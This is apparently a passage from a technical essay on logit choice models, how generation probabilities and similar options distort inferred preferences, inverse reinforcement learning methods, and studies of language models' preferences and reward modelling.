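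She sees a film only if all n ideas were films, which happens with probability 0.8^n, so she visits the museum with probability 1 − 0.8^n. That is 20% of evenings if she stops at her first idea, 36% with two ideas, 48.8% with three and 59% with four. Her tastes are the same in every case, but an observer who assumes she prefers whatever she does most often will get her ranking wrong unless she has at least four ideas.

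### Taking the best of n ideas

The same reasoning works for any number of options. Let q(x) be the generation probability of option x, meaning the chance that one attempt to think of something yields x. Let F(x) be the sum of q over x and every option she ranks below it. The probability that none of her n ideas is better than x is F(x)^n, and the probability that all of them are worse than x is (F(x) − q(x))^n. She picks x when x has come to mind and nothing better has, so

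p(x) = F(x)^n − (F(x) − q(x))^n

Machine-learning researchers use this procedure to get better answers from language models. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) describes best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes n responses to a prompt, a reward function scores them, and the procedure returns the highest-scoring one.

An observer who knows n but not q can't infer anything about her ranking, because every ranking fits her choices. He can pick any ranking and add up the choice probabilities from the bottom, which gives F(x)^n for each option. Taking the nth root gives F(x), and subtracting neighbouring values gives a q that would produce her choices. With three ideas, the woman above sees a film 51.2% of the time and visits the museum 48.8% of the time. A woman who prefers films, but has a 78.7% chance of thinking of the museum with each idea, would choose them in the same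 percentages, since 0.787^3 is about 0.488.

### When the choice among ideas is also random

Now suppose she chooses among her ideas by the logit formula instead of always taking the best one. The museum's utility exceeds the film's by 1, so if each comes to mind once, she picks the museum 73% of the time. The table compares this with the earlier case.

| Number of ideas | Museum visits if she takes the best | Museum visits if she chooses by logit |
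|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 36% | 27% |
| 3 | 49% | 31% |
| 4 | 59% | 33% |
| 10 | 89% | 37% |
| No limit | 100% | 40% |

If she picks the best option she thinks of, the observer will eventually correct his mistake as she thinks of more options. If she chooses by logit, the museum's share levels off at about 40%, so he will think she prefers films no matter how long she thinks.

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* gives an exact formula for the logit case. Writing u(x) for the utility of x and X_1 to X_(n−1) for her other ideas, it is

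p(x) = q(x) exp(u(x)) × average of n / (exp(u(x)) + exp(u(X_1)) + … + exp(u(X_(n−1))))

The n appears because any of her n ideas could be the one she acts on. As n grows, the sum in the denominator, divided by n, approaches the average of exp(u) over everything she might think of. That average is the same whichever option we started with, so

p(x) = q(x) exp(u(x)) / sum over y of q(y) exp(u(y))

and the log odds between two options are

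ln(p(x)/p(y)) = [u(x) + ln q(x)] − [u(y) + ln q(y)]

Her choices therefore reveal only the sum u + ln q. More data won't help the observer separate the two terms, because any utilities he proposes will fit her choices if he makes the generation probabilities q(x) proportional to p(x) exp(−u(x)).

The paper proves that the gap between the exact and limiting formulas, measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, shrinks in proportion to 1/n. But the gap can be large at first if one option is far better than the rest and rarely comes to mind, since the agent can't choose it until she thinks of it. If its generation probability is 1 in 1,000, she will need on the order of a thousand ideas, far more than people have when they compare two to four options.

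The formula also applies a separate taste shock to each idea, so thinking of the film three times gives it three chances of a favourable one. If she evaluated each distinct option only once, after enough ideas she would be comparing one film with one museum visit, and would pick the museum 73% of the time regardless of q. The limiting formula is most plausible when there are a great many possible options and she seldom thinks of the same one twice.

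### Familiar options and valued options

How far wrong an observer goes by treating u + ln q as utility depends on where q comes from. Suppose q reflects only familiarity. The woman passes a cinema every day, so films come to mind four times as often as museums, but she likes the two equally. She will see four films for every museum visit, and an observer who applies the ordinary logit formula will conclude that she values a film more than a museum visit by ln 4, or about 1.39. In the table, where she prefers the museum by 1, the observer will conclude that she prefers the film by 0.39.

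The error is milder if people think more often of the options they value. Suppose q(x) is proportional to exp(k u(x)) for some positive k. Then

p(x) is proportional to exp(k u(x)) × exp(u(x)) = exp((1 + k) u(x))

The observer gets the order right but overstates every difference by a factor of 1 + k. If k is 1 and she prefers the museum to a film by 1, she goes to the museum 88% of the time and he infers a difference of 2. If he then offers her a straight choice between the two, he will expect her to pick the museum 88% of the time, but she will pick it only 73% of the time. He will also misjudge how people differ, because someone whose values more strongly affect which options she thinks of will seem to care more about everything.

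The experiments on what comes to mind suggest that q depends more on an option's general value than on its present value. If q is proportional to exp(k g), where g is general value, her choices reveal u + k g instead of u, so even the inferred order of her preferences can be wrong. For the cook with a vegetarian guest, steak may have a high g and a low u, so an observer could wrongly infer that she prefers it to a vegetarian dish.

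### The same formula without any forgetting

An agent who has every option in mind can produce the same choices. Matějka and McKay (2015), in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, study someone who knows what her options are but not how good each one is. She can find out more before choosing, at a cost of λ for each unit of uncertainty she removes. They measure uncertainty by entropy, which makes the cost roughly proportional to the number of yes-or-no questions she asks. She decides which questions are worth it. Matějka and McKay prove that if option i has a true payoff of v_i, she picks it with probability

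P(i) = P0(i) exp(v_i/λ) / sum over j of P0(j) exp(v_j/λ)

Here P0(i) is her average probability of picking i across all the situations she thinks possible. If nothing distinguishes the options beforehand, P0 is equal for all of them and the formula becomes the ordinary logit. If information is free, she always picks the best option.

This is the sampling formula with P0 in place of q and v/λ in place of u. If a woman rarely visits museums, an observer can't tell from her choices whether she forgets that they exist or remembers them but expects little and doesn't bother to check what is on.

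But P0 depends on her beliefs and on the cost of information, so it can shift when her options change. Matějka and McKay prove this with an example, retold here as a day out. A picnic is worth 1 in sunshine and 0 in rain, and a café is worth 1/2 in any weather. If rain is likely enough, she always goes to the café without checking the forecast. Then she gets the option of running an umbrella stall, which would make a large profit in the rain and an equally large loss in the sun. Now the forecast is worth checking, and when it predicts sun, she chooses the picnic. Adding the stall has made the picnic more likely, which cannot happen in any random utility model.

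The exponential form also depends on measuring the cost of information by entropy. Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues (2020) show in *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* that with other cost measures, and with prior beliefs held fixed, a rationally inattentive agent's choices can match any random utility model with additive shocks.

### Language models trained with a penalty

The formula appears a third time in the training of language models. Developers often train a model to earn a high reward while penalising it for moving away from a reference model, such as the version they started with. Let q(x) be the probability that the reference model gives response x, let r(x) be the reward, and let λ set the size of the penalty. Training looks for the probabilities p that maximise

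sum over x of p(x) × [r(x) − λ ln(p(x)/q(x))]

To find them, define Z as the sum of q(y) exp(r(y)/λ) over every response y, and define

p*(x) = q(x) exp(r(x)/λ) / Z

Rearranging this gives r(x) = λ ln(p*(x)/q(x)) + λ ln Z. Substituting that for r(x) turns the objective into

λ ln Z − λ × sum over x of p(x) ln(p(x)/p*(x))

The remaining sum is the KL divergence of p from p*. It is never negative and equals zero only when p and p* are the same, so p* is optimal. Under p*, the probability of a response is again proportional to its generation probability times the exponential of its scaled value.

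If the reference model gives every response the same probability, the penalty amounts to a bonus for randomness and p* is the ordinary logit. Rawat and Rust describe soft Q-learning, which adds such a bonus so that a learning program keeps trying all available actions.

A trained model may therefore give an answer often because training rewarded it or because the reference model already gave it often. Anyone with access to both models can separate the two causes, since λ ln(p*(x)/q(x)) equals the reward apart from a constant. The calculation assumes that training reached the optimum, which it may not have. It recovers what the developers rewarded, but does not show whether the model also values that in some further sense.

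### Splitting an option into duplicates

In the sampling formula, painting half the buses blue need not reduce the car's share of passengers, whereas in the ordinary logit model it does. Suppose a car and a bus have equal utilities and each comes to mind half the time. If the bus's generation probability is split evenly between a red bus and a blue one, the traveller still takes the car half the time and each bus a quarter of the time. This is because the formula weights each option's term in the denominator by its generation probability q, and splitting q between duplicates leaves the sum unchanged.

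Rationally inattentive agents behave the same way. Matějka and McKay prove that if an agent knows in advance that two options will be equally good, she treats them as one, so adding a duplicate doesn't change the probability that she chooses any of the other options.

When the traveller samples options, though, this works only if buses in total come to mind as often as before. If the blue buses are so striking that buses now come to mind 60% of the time, the car's share will fall to 40%, even though nobody likes buses any better.

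An observer who ignores q can still misjudge the options after a perfect split. He sees the traveller take the car twice as often as the red bus and infers that the car is better by ln 2, when the two are equally good. Options that are described more finely look less valuable to him. A language model can word the same answer in many ways, so an analyst who compares the probabilities of exact sentences will underrate any answer that has many wordings.

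### How an observer can separate value from generation

The simplest remedy is to know q. In the table's last row, the log odds of the museum against the film are −0.39. The observer subtracts the difference in ln q, which is −1.39, and recovers the true preference of 1. If she had only three ideas, the same correction would give 0.59, because the limiting formula assumes many more. If she acted on her first idea, it would give zero, because her choice probabilities would equal q. If she always takes the best of her ideas, an observer who knows q can recover her ranking whenever n is at least 2, because the ratio of an option's choice probability to its probability under q is always higher for options she ranks higher. With three ideas, this ratio is 2.4 for the museum and 0.64 for the film.

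An observer who doesn't know q can vary n. He could make her act on her first idea on some evenings, which would show him q directly, and let her think for as long as she likes on others. If she takes the best of her ideas, even a change from three ideas to four is informative. Suppose she chooses the museum 49% of the time with three ideas. With four, that share rises to 59% if she prefers museums, but falls to 38% if she prefers films and each idea has a 79% chance of being the museum. The observer needs to know only that she had more ideas, not how many. But this inference assumes that later ideas come from the same q as earlier ones. Chess and handball players tended to have their better ideas first, so extra time may change the kind of ideas she has as well as the number.

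He can also change what the options are worth while q stays fixed. If the museum drops its entrance fee for a week and comes to mind as often as usual, ln q is the same in both weeks and cancels from the comparison. The change in the log odds then measures what the fee is worth to her. As with the two chocolate bars, this doesn't show which option she likes more overall.

To learn that, he needs a situation in which two options lead to the same result. Matějka and McKay discuss choices whose prizes are mugs, pens and T-shirts. Suppose the contents of two drawers change from day to day. When both hold a mug, a woman opens the left drawer three times as often as the right. The prizes are identical, so the weights on the drawers must be 3 to 1. When the left drawer holds a pen and the right one a mug, she opens them equally often, so the mug must be worth ln 3, or about 1.1, more than the pen.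 Matějka and McKay prove that if she sometimes takes at least three of the available actions, such weights and utilities exist if and only if two conditions hold. One is that the odds between two actions with the same result don't depend on what that result is. An everyday equivalent for self-generated options is hard to find, since films and museum visits don't have interchangeable results.

Another way to remove q is to record the ideas she rejected, because her choice among the options that came to mind depends only on their utilities. On evenings when she has thought of one film and one museum visit, she goes to the museum 73% of the time, however rare those evenings are. The observer learns nothing from evenings when she has only one idea. The method also fails if her mood affects both what she thinks of and what she picks, for example if she thinks of calling a friend only when she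 feels sociable and is then more likely to do it.

Finally, he can write down her own ideas from previous weeks and offer them to her as a menu. She can then choose the museum without having to think of it herself, so her choice no longer depends on q, and he can apply the logit formula to a list he knows. However, her choices from a supplied list can differ from her choices among ideas she comes up with herself.

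### What language models choose from menus

Most studies of language models' preferences use menus that the researchers wrote. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, compiled 500 descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They gave 23 models pairs of these outcomes and asked which one the model would prefer, accepting only "A" or "B" as an answer. They put each pair in both orders, because position can affect the answer, and fitted a probit model with independent shocks:

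P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of an outcome's utility, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Larger models made more consistent choices. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Some preferences were disturbing. For example, the choices of OpenAI's GPT-4o implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

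The menu may have produced part of this result. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) objects that Mazeika and colleagues gave the models no way to express indifference. In its own experiment, a model's answers on a four-point scale with no neutral option ranked countries by the value of their people's lives, but a five-point scale let the model value all lives equally. The paper concludes that such answers come more from the format than from stable preferences. That seems too strong a conclusion about the forced choices, since answers that came only from the format probably wouldn't fit one ranking across hundreds of outcomes. But a nearly indifferent model can also produce a consistent ranking, and the neutral answer may be closer to how it would treat people in practice.

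Allowing neutral answers also changes how well the principles a model states in the abstract agree with the preferences it reveals in concrete scenarios. According to *Mind the Gap* (2026), the correlation between the two rises substantially when models can answer the abstract questions neutrally but must pick an option in the scenarios. It falls to around zero or below when they can answer neutrally in the scenarios, because many models then keep answering that it depends or that they have no preference.

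Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made the choices more consequential by requiring 20 models to perform the task they picked. The models shared some preferences, such as explaining a concept over giving relationship advice, and more capable models had stronger and more coherent preferences. *Social Priors* (2026) uses the same method with 30 creative and 30 tedious tasks and adds an option to do neither, with its utility fixed at zero. An observer can then distinguish a model that likes both tasks from one that is picking the less unpleasant of the two.

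### Menu choices and open-ended behaviour

A model at work usually has to generate its own response, so q matters again. Mazeika and colleagues tested whether menu utilities carry over to this setting by asking questions without listing any answers. One question was which painting the model would save from a fire at the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum in Boston. They compared the model's reply with their utility estimates for all the possible answers. The largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time, and smaller models did so less often.

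Mazeika and colleagues take this as a sign that larger models increasingly use their utilities to make decisions. Familiarity could explain some of the agreement, because a famous painting is likely both to come to mind first and to be chosen from a menu. It could also explain some of the disagreement, if a model names a famous painting but would have picked a lesser-known one had it been offered.

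Other comparisons give mixed results. In *Generative Value Conflicts Reveal LLM Priorities*, Liu, Ghate and colleagues (2026) generated scenarios in which two values conflict and ranked models' values by their free-text responses. Models gave less priority to protective values such as avoiding harm, and more to personal ones such as the user's autonomy, in open-ended responses than in multiple-choice answers. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review, reports that the values models express on questionnaires often differ from those they show in open-ended interaction. But *GYROval* (2026) cites Moore and colleagues, who found models relatively consistent across multiple-choice and open-ended questions, and Kabir and colleagues, who found stronger cultural differences without fixed answers.

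In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) asked whether models work harder for outcomes they prefer. They estimated the utilities of seven models from pairwise choices about saving lives and adopting policies, and these utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. Then they had the models write essays, translations, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures for a competition. They told each model that if its entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low.

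Judges who couldn't see the promise preferred the entry written for the higher-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%). None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement. The judges could detect better work, since entries written when the models were urged to do well won 76.8% of the time. The models also responded to some promised outcomes. When winning would fund something harmful, their entries won only 40.5% of the time against entries with no sponsor.

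This is good evidence that a menu preference need not act as an incentive. It doesn't show what a model would do when deciding among its own ideas, because every model had to write the assigned piece. The result also doesn't extend to all behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman describe work by Slama and colleagues, also from 2026, in which models' preferences predicted their advice on donations and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that models persisted for different lengths of time at a task depending on who would receive the resulting donation.

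The sampling formula suggests a way to measure how much of the gap between menu choices and open-ended answers comes from generation. A researcher could repeatedly ask a model to name any painting in the museum, without mentioning a fire, and use the frequencies to estimate q. Suppose the model names one painting 80% of the time and another 20%, but when asked which it would save, it names the first 60% of the time and the second 40%. The log odds have moved by about 1 in favour of the second painting, so the formula implies that the model prefers it, even though it saves the first more often. On a menu of just those two, it should then pick the second about 73% of the time. If it doesn't, generation isn't the whole explanation, or mentioning a fire changes which paintings the model generates.

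## Which inverse reinforcement learning methods inherit the independence assumption

Most demonstrations used in inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) are a series of decisions, each of which changes what the agent can do next. For example, a driver crossing a city may turn right at the first junction to reach a particular road later. To apply the logit formula to her journey, an observer must first decide whether she was choosing a turn, a whole route, or a rule for what to do at every junction. IRL methods differ on this, so they apply the independence of irrelevant alternatives to different kinds of choice, and some don't use it at all.

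IRL is also used in practice to study route choice. In the largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of, researchers used a model with 360 million parameters to infer people's route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips.

### States, actions and the value of an action

IRL researchers usually describe the agent's situation as a Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in a state s, such as a junction, and takes an action a, such as turning right. The action earns a reward r(s, a), which is usually negative for a driver because every stretch of road takes time. It also leads to a new state s′, which sometimes depends partly on chance. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. If the agent cares less about later rewards, the model multiplies them by a discount factor β, between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay.

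The value of an action, written Q, includes the rewards that come after it. If the agent acts as well as possible from the next step on, then

Q\*(s, a) = r(s, a) + β × average of V\*(s′) over the states that may follow

V\*(s) = the largest Q\*(s, a) among the actions available in s

The Q\* of turning right is therefore the reward for the next stretch of road plus the most reward the driver can get from the end of it. In the standard problem, the observer knows the map and sees what the driver did, but must infer the reward r.

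### Four accounts of how the agent chooses

To infer rewards, the observer must assume something about how rewards lead to actions. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) gives formulas for three common assumptions. A fourth assumption comes from the maximum entropy method of 2008.

The simplest assumption is that the agent's policy is optimal. If the driver turns left, then left has at least as high a Q\* as any other turn. Ng and Russell's founding 2000 work assumed this implicitly, according to *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Cundy and Filan, 2018). Abbeel and Ng's 2004 method writes the reward as a weighted sum of features, such as distance and tolls, and looks for weights under which the demonstrated behaviour outperforms other policies by the widest possible margin.

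These methods have no choice probabilities, so they don't assume IIA. Adding a duplicate of a road to the map doesn't change which route is best. But the methods do assume that the agent could have followed any policy the map allows. A driver who has never heard of the tunnel will seem to have judged it no better than the bridge, just as the peanut buyer seemed to have rejected the cheap packet. The methods also leave many rewards possible. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it fits any behaviour.

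Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian IRL (2007) allows for mistakes. It assumes that in each state the agent picks an action by the logit formula, with Q\* as the utility:

P(a in s) = exp(Q\*(s, a)) / sum over b of exp(Q\*(s, b))

The observer starts with a probability for each possible reward function and updates it using Bayes' rule. The model is slightly odd because the driver chooses imperfectly at every junction but values each turn as if she will choose perfectly from then on. Cundy and Filan describe a self-consistent version in which she accounts for her future mistakes when valuing each turn.

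Maximum entropy IRL, which Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, treats the whole trajectory as one option. Many probability distributions over routes could match the average distance, tolls and other features of the observed journeys. The method picks the one with the highest entropy, meaning the most evenly spread. When every action has a certain result, this gives

P(trajectory) = exp(R(trajectory)) / sum of exp(R) over all trajectories

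where R is a trajectory's total reward. This is the logit formula again, with routes in place of jams.

This method can mispredict choices when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose the left-hand road always gives a reward of −1, and the right-hand road gives 0 when it is clear and −4 when it is jammed, which happens half the time. The right-hand road averages −2, so a sensible driver would usually go left. Ziebart and colleagues' approximation for uncertain environments multiplies each trajectory's exp(R) by the probability of its chance events, which treats a lucky journey partly as something the driver chose. The right-hand road gets a total weight of 0.51 and the left-hand road 0.37, so the model predicts that she will go right 58% of the time.

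Maximum causal entropy IRL, from 2010, corrects this by averaging over chance events before comparing actions. It assumes that

P(a in s) = exp(Q_soft(s, a)) / sum over b of exp(Q_soft(s, b))

Q_soft(s, a) = r(s, a) + β × average of V_soft(s′)

V_soft(s) = ln(sum over a of exp(Q_soft(s, a)))

In the traffic example, it predicts she will go right 27% of the time. The formulas are the same as in Bayesian IRL except that V_soft, known as a log-sum, replaces the maximum.

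### The equivalence with dynamic discrete choice

Economists already had this last model. In 1987 John Rust studied how the superintendent of a bus depot decided when to replace engines, a problem in which the value of waiting depends on later decisions. Rust extended McFadden's logit model by giving each action a new Gumbel shock at each decision, which only the agent sees.

Because she doesn't yet know the shocks she will find in later states, she values a state by the average, over possible shocks, of the best total she could get there. For independent Gumbel shocks with a mean of zero, that average equals V_soft. Rawat and Rust show that the two models therefore have the same Q values and choice probabilities.

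Rust's model and the machine-learning version differ in what the log-sum means. The machine-learning version has no shocks. Instead, the agent gets a bonus for being unpredictable: taking an action that she takes with probability P adds −ln P, so the bonus on average equals the entropy of her choice. In Rust's model, −ln P is the average shock to an action when she takes it. If she takes a road only a quarter of the time, its shock averages about 1.39 when she does, because she takes it only when something makes it unusually attractive. Rawat and Rust find it unclear why people would care about entropy itself.

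The two fields also share an identification problem. If an observer sets the reward of every action to the logarithm of the probability that the agent takes it, the model fits the agent's behaviour perfectly, whatever her true rewards are. Suppose a driver who follows the model and values all routes equally turns right two-thirds of the time, because the road on the right later forks. The observer can explain this by giving the right turn a reward of ln(2/3), the left turn ln(1/3), and each branch of the fork ln(1/2). If the council replaces the fork with a single direct road, the driver's true rewards imply that she will turn right half the time, but the observer's rewards still imply two-thirds.

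Economists often solve this by assuming that they know the reward of one action in every state. Rawat and Rust warn that if this assumption is wrong, the model can still fit perfectly but make wrong predictions. They also cite a proof by Cao and colleagues that observing the agent in two environments can identify the reward up to a constant, if the agent's actions have sufficiently different effects in each.

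### One route left, two routes right

Suppose a driver can reach her destination by one route on the left or two on the right. The right-hand routes share their first stretch, then fork into nearly identical roads. We ignore discounting, and all three routes are equally good, so we set each one's total reward to zero. *A Recursive Logit Model with Choice Aversion* (Knies, Lorca and Melo, 2020) uses the same kind of network to illustrate the red bus problem on roads.

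In Bayesian IRL, left and right both have a Q\* of 0, so she takes each half the time. If she turns right, she chooses evenly between the two routes at the fork, so the three routes have probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Maximum entropy IRL gives each route a probability of 1/3. Maximum causal entropy IRL does too, because the fork has a V_soft of ln 2, which makes her turn right twice as often as left.

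| Method | What the agent chooses | Where IIA holds | Prediction for the three routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimality and margin methods | A policy, always the best | No choice probabilities | Any split, since all are best |
| Bayesian IRL | An action, by logit over Q\* | Between actions in one state | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 |
| Maximum entropy IRL | A trajectory, by logit over total reward | Between trajectories | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
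| Maximum causal entropy IRL | An action, by logit over Q_soft | Between actions in one state, and between trajectories if nothing is left to chance and there is no discounting | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |

Suppose drivers split evenly between left and right, and those who go right split evenly at the fork. The left-hand route is then twice as popular as either of the others, so a maximum entropy observer infers that each right-hand route's reward is lower by ln 2, or about 0.69. If both right-hand routes run beside a river, the observer may conclude that drivers dislike rivers. With ten near-identical routes on the right, the observer would infer a difference of ln 10, or about 2.3.

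Bayesian IRL makes the opposite mistake if drivers take each route a third of the time. Two-thirds of them turn right, so the observer infers that the right turn is better by ln 2, even though the routes are equally good. The optimality methods rate all three routes equally in both cases, because they don't account for how often drivers take each one.

### Independence at a junction and across routes

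Bayesian and maximum causal entropy IRL both assume independence of irrelevant alternatives at each step, because the odds between two actions depend only on the difference in their Q values. If a road junction gains a third exit, the odds of a driver taking one of the original exits over the other stay the same, provided neither leads back to that junction.

The two methods respond differently when a later option is removed. Suppose the council closes one branch of the right-hand fork. Under Bayesian IRL, the right turn is still worth 0, so the left-hand route keeps its share of 1/2 and the remaining right-hand route rises from 1/4 to 1/2. The odds between those two routes fall from 2 to 1, so IIA doesn't hold for whole routes. Under maximum causal entropy IRL, both routes rise from 1/3 to 1/2 and the odds between them stay even.

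Cundy and Filan write that the logit model of behaviour violates IIA. An agent who uses it to choose each turn can violate IIA over whole routes, but the formula implies IIA for a single decision.

The log-sum also raises the value of a turn when the additional branch is bad. Suppose one right-hand route is as good as the left and the other is worse by 2. Bayesian IRL predicts that the driver will turn right 50% of the time, because it assumes she expects to avoid the bad branch. In the self-consistent version, she expects to take that branch occasionally by mistake, so the prediction falls to 44%. Maximum causal entropy IRL predicts 53%. Under Rust's interpretation, this higher figure is reasonable if the shocks are real, since even a slow road is sometimes the best one on a given day. But nearly identical roads share most of their shocks, so having both adds little value.

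### The charge of label bias

In 2008, Ziebart and colleagues discussed three equally good routes with the same layout and drew the opposite conclusion. They thought each route should have probability 1/3, and they criticized methods that model one action at a time for assigning 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. They called this fault label bias, a term from research on labeling the words of a sentence in sequence. These methods divide the probability of reaching each junction among its exits, so a route with many forks can get a small probability however good it is.

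The effect can make a worse route more likely than a better one. Suppose the right turn leads to ten routes, each better than the left-hand route by 0.5. Bayesian IRL predicts that 38% of drivers will go left and about 6% will take each right-hand route. Maximum entropy IRL gives the left-hand route about 6% and each of the others about 9%.

Which prediction is better depends on how the ten routes differ. If they pass through ten different villages, a driver has ten chances of finding one that appeals to her that day, and maximum entropy is probably closer to the truth. If they are ten lanes of the same highway, the extra lanes shouldn't attract many more drivers. Neither method distinguishes these cases, because neither accounts for how similar the routes are.

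Bayesian IRL seems to handle the two right-hand routes well only because they share a first stretch. If all three routes started at a single roundabout and two of them ran side by side to the destination, Bayesian IRL would also give each route a probability of 1/3. An analyst can therefore change the method's predictions by drawing a junction differently, even if the roads look much the same to drivers.

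### Corrections from route-choice research

Transport researchers call Rust's kind of model, applied to roads, a recursive logit. Mai and colleagues published a nested recursive logit in 2015 that lets the size of the shocks vary from place to place. If μ is their scale at the fork, compared with 1 at the first junction, the value of the fork becomes

V(fork) = μ ln(sum over branches of exp(Q/μ))

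In the example this is μ ln 2, so drivers turn right with probability 2^μ / (1 + 2^μ). This matches the nested logit's formula for the car and the two buses, except that μ replaces 1 − σ and the road map determines the nests. Knies and colleagues report that Mai and colleagues let μ depend on the number of exits and found that μ was smaller where there were more exits.

The same approach can apply to shopping baskets. *Network-based Representations and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models for Multiple Discrete Choice Analysis* (2023) represents each combination of items as a path through a network and uses the nested recursive logit to account for similarities between combinations. But the nested recursive logit has only one scale for all the links leaving a node, so in a road network it can't group two of the three exits from a roundabout.

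Knies and colleagues instead subtract a penalty of κ times the logarithm of the number of exits from each junction's value. They interpret κ as a dislike of having to choose. In an ordinary recursive logit, κ is 0 and drivers are "choice-loving", because any new exit raises a junction's value. With a κ of 1, the penalty at the fork cancels the ln 2 that its two exits add to its value, and the predicted probabilities become 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4.

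Unlike the nested model, this one can violate regularity. Suppose the right turn first leads to a single road as good as the left, and the council adds a branch that is worse by 2. With a κ of 1, the left-hand route's share rises from 50% to 64%, because drivers worry about taking the bad branch by accident. Knies and colleagues report that GPS data from a real road network support such a penalty. But the penalty also corrects for overlapping routes, so a positive κ alone doesn't show that drivers dislike having more options. A better test would be whether adding a bad branch drives traffic away from a junction.

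None of these models requires a list of routes, because the analyst can calculate values backwards from the destination, one junction at a time. But the choice set still contains every route on the map, and infinitely many if the driver could go round in circles. Cundy and Filan describe someone crossing a city who chooses between walking and taking a taxi, and never thinks of borrowing a friend's bicycle, although that might be quickest. An observer who includes the bicycle among her options may conclude that she enjoys sitting in taxis, and giving similar routes shared shocks won't correct this mistake.

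### Weighting trajectories by similarity

The problem of similar options is worse for a robot arm than for a driver, because the arm can follow a continuous range of paths, and any path has countless close neighbours. Bobu and colleagues propose a model called LESS, for "Limiting Errors due to Similar Selections", which divides each trajectory's logit weight by a measure of how crowded its surroundings are:

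P(trajectory x) is proportional to exp(R(x)) / sum over all trajectories y of s(x, y)

For continuous paths, the sum becomes an integral. The similarity s(x, y) is highest when x and y have the same features and falls along a bell curve as their features grow further apart. In the road example, each right-hand route has a near-copy and the left-hand route has none, so the left-hand route gets a weight of 1 and each right-hand route gets 1/2. The resulting probabilities are 1/2 for the left-hand route and 1/4 for each right-hand route. Unlike Bayesian IRL, LESS gives this answer for the roundabout too.

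The result depends on the width of the bell curve. The model becomes the ordinary logit if the curve is very narrow, because no two routes count as similar, and also if it is very wide, because all routes count as equally similar and the correction cancels. Bobu and colleagues choose the width automatically by fitting the curve to a sample of trajectories.

"LESS is More" tested the LESS model on people recruited online, who chose a path across a grid with an obstacle in the middle. Of 80 participants, 77 passed an attention check. The control group saw one good path on the left, one good path on the right and a bad path through the obstacle, and 47.5% chose left. The second group also saw two more paths on the right, with the same length and number of turns as the original, and 41% chose left. Based on the control group's choices, the ordinary logit (the Boltzmann model) predicts that 23%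 of the second group would choose left, while LESS predicts 47.5%.

The 41% differed significantly from the logit prediction but not from the LESS prediction. But only 37 people saw the additional paths, and the test treated the control group's 47.5% as exact, though it came from 40 people. Allowing for sampling error in both groups, the result is about 1.8 standard errors from the logit prediction, a little short of the usual threshold for significance. The study supports counting similar paths as less than full options more strongly than it supports the particular discount LESS applies. Because participants could see every path, it also doesn't show which paths they would have come up with on their own.

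Bobu and colleagues then tested whether LESS helps a robot infer rewards. In a simulated grid with two objects, they generated 1,200 sets of demonstrations from LESS and another 1,200 from the ordinary logit. Each model inferred the true reward better than the other did when the demonstrations were its own, so whether LESS helps depends on how people behave. LESS still did better on its own demonstrations when the robot didn't know about two features that made paths similar.

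The simulations also show that with the ordinary logit, a robot learns too much from a demonstration that few other paths resemble and too little from one that many resemble, because similar paths add to the denominator under any reward that favours the demonstration. In one case, two of several demonstrations passed close to one object, but many paths resembled them, so they barely affected the inference and the robot became confident that the person wanted to avoid both objects. This was correct, but if few paths had resembled those two demonstrations, the robot could have been just as confident of the wrong answer.

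Finally, 12 people physically guided a robot arm carrying a coffee mug, and one task was to keep the mug away from a laptop. Because the robot couldn't consider every possible path, the researchers gave it ten random samples of paths and checked whether its conclusions agreed. With samples of 10, 30 or 100 paths, LESS gave more consistent conclusions about a person's laptop demonstration than the logit. With 300 or 1,000 paths, there was no clear difference. When the robot learned from all 12 people at once, the logit was more consistent. Nobody knew the participants' true rewards, so these results don't show which model was more accurate.

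### Reward models trained on comparisons

Developers of language models also infer rewards from choices, but they usually use people's comparisons of responses instead of demonstrations. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, analyse this method together with maximum entropy IRL, since both assume that people choose by the logit formula. To model rankings of several responses, they use the Plackett–Luce model, in which a person picks the best response by the logit formula, then the best of those left, and so on. IIA therefore applies at every stage.

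*RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong et al., 2023) shows how this can reverse a preference. Suppose a model is guessing people's favourite pets, and 60% of people prefer cats and 40% prefer dogs. Offered "cat" and "dog", they choose "cat" 60% of the time, and the logit formula correctly values it more highly, by ln 1.5. If the developer adds "feline" and the cat lovers split evenly between the two words, the shares become 30% for "cat", 30% for "feline" and 40% for "dog". The formula then values "dog" most highly, by ln(4/3), and a language model trained to maximise this reward would answer "dog".

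Asking people to rank all three words removes the reversal, because cat lovers then put both cat words above "dog". Fitting the Plackett–Luce model to their full rankings correctly puts "cat" ahead of "dog", but the gap of ln 2 is too large. Splitting each ranking into pairs, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, gives the correct gap of ln 1.5. Zhu and colleagues prove that fitting full rankings uses the data more efficiently, but their proof assumes that the Plackett–Luce model is true, which it isn't in this example.

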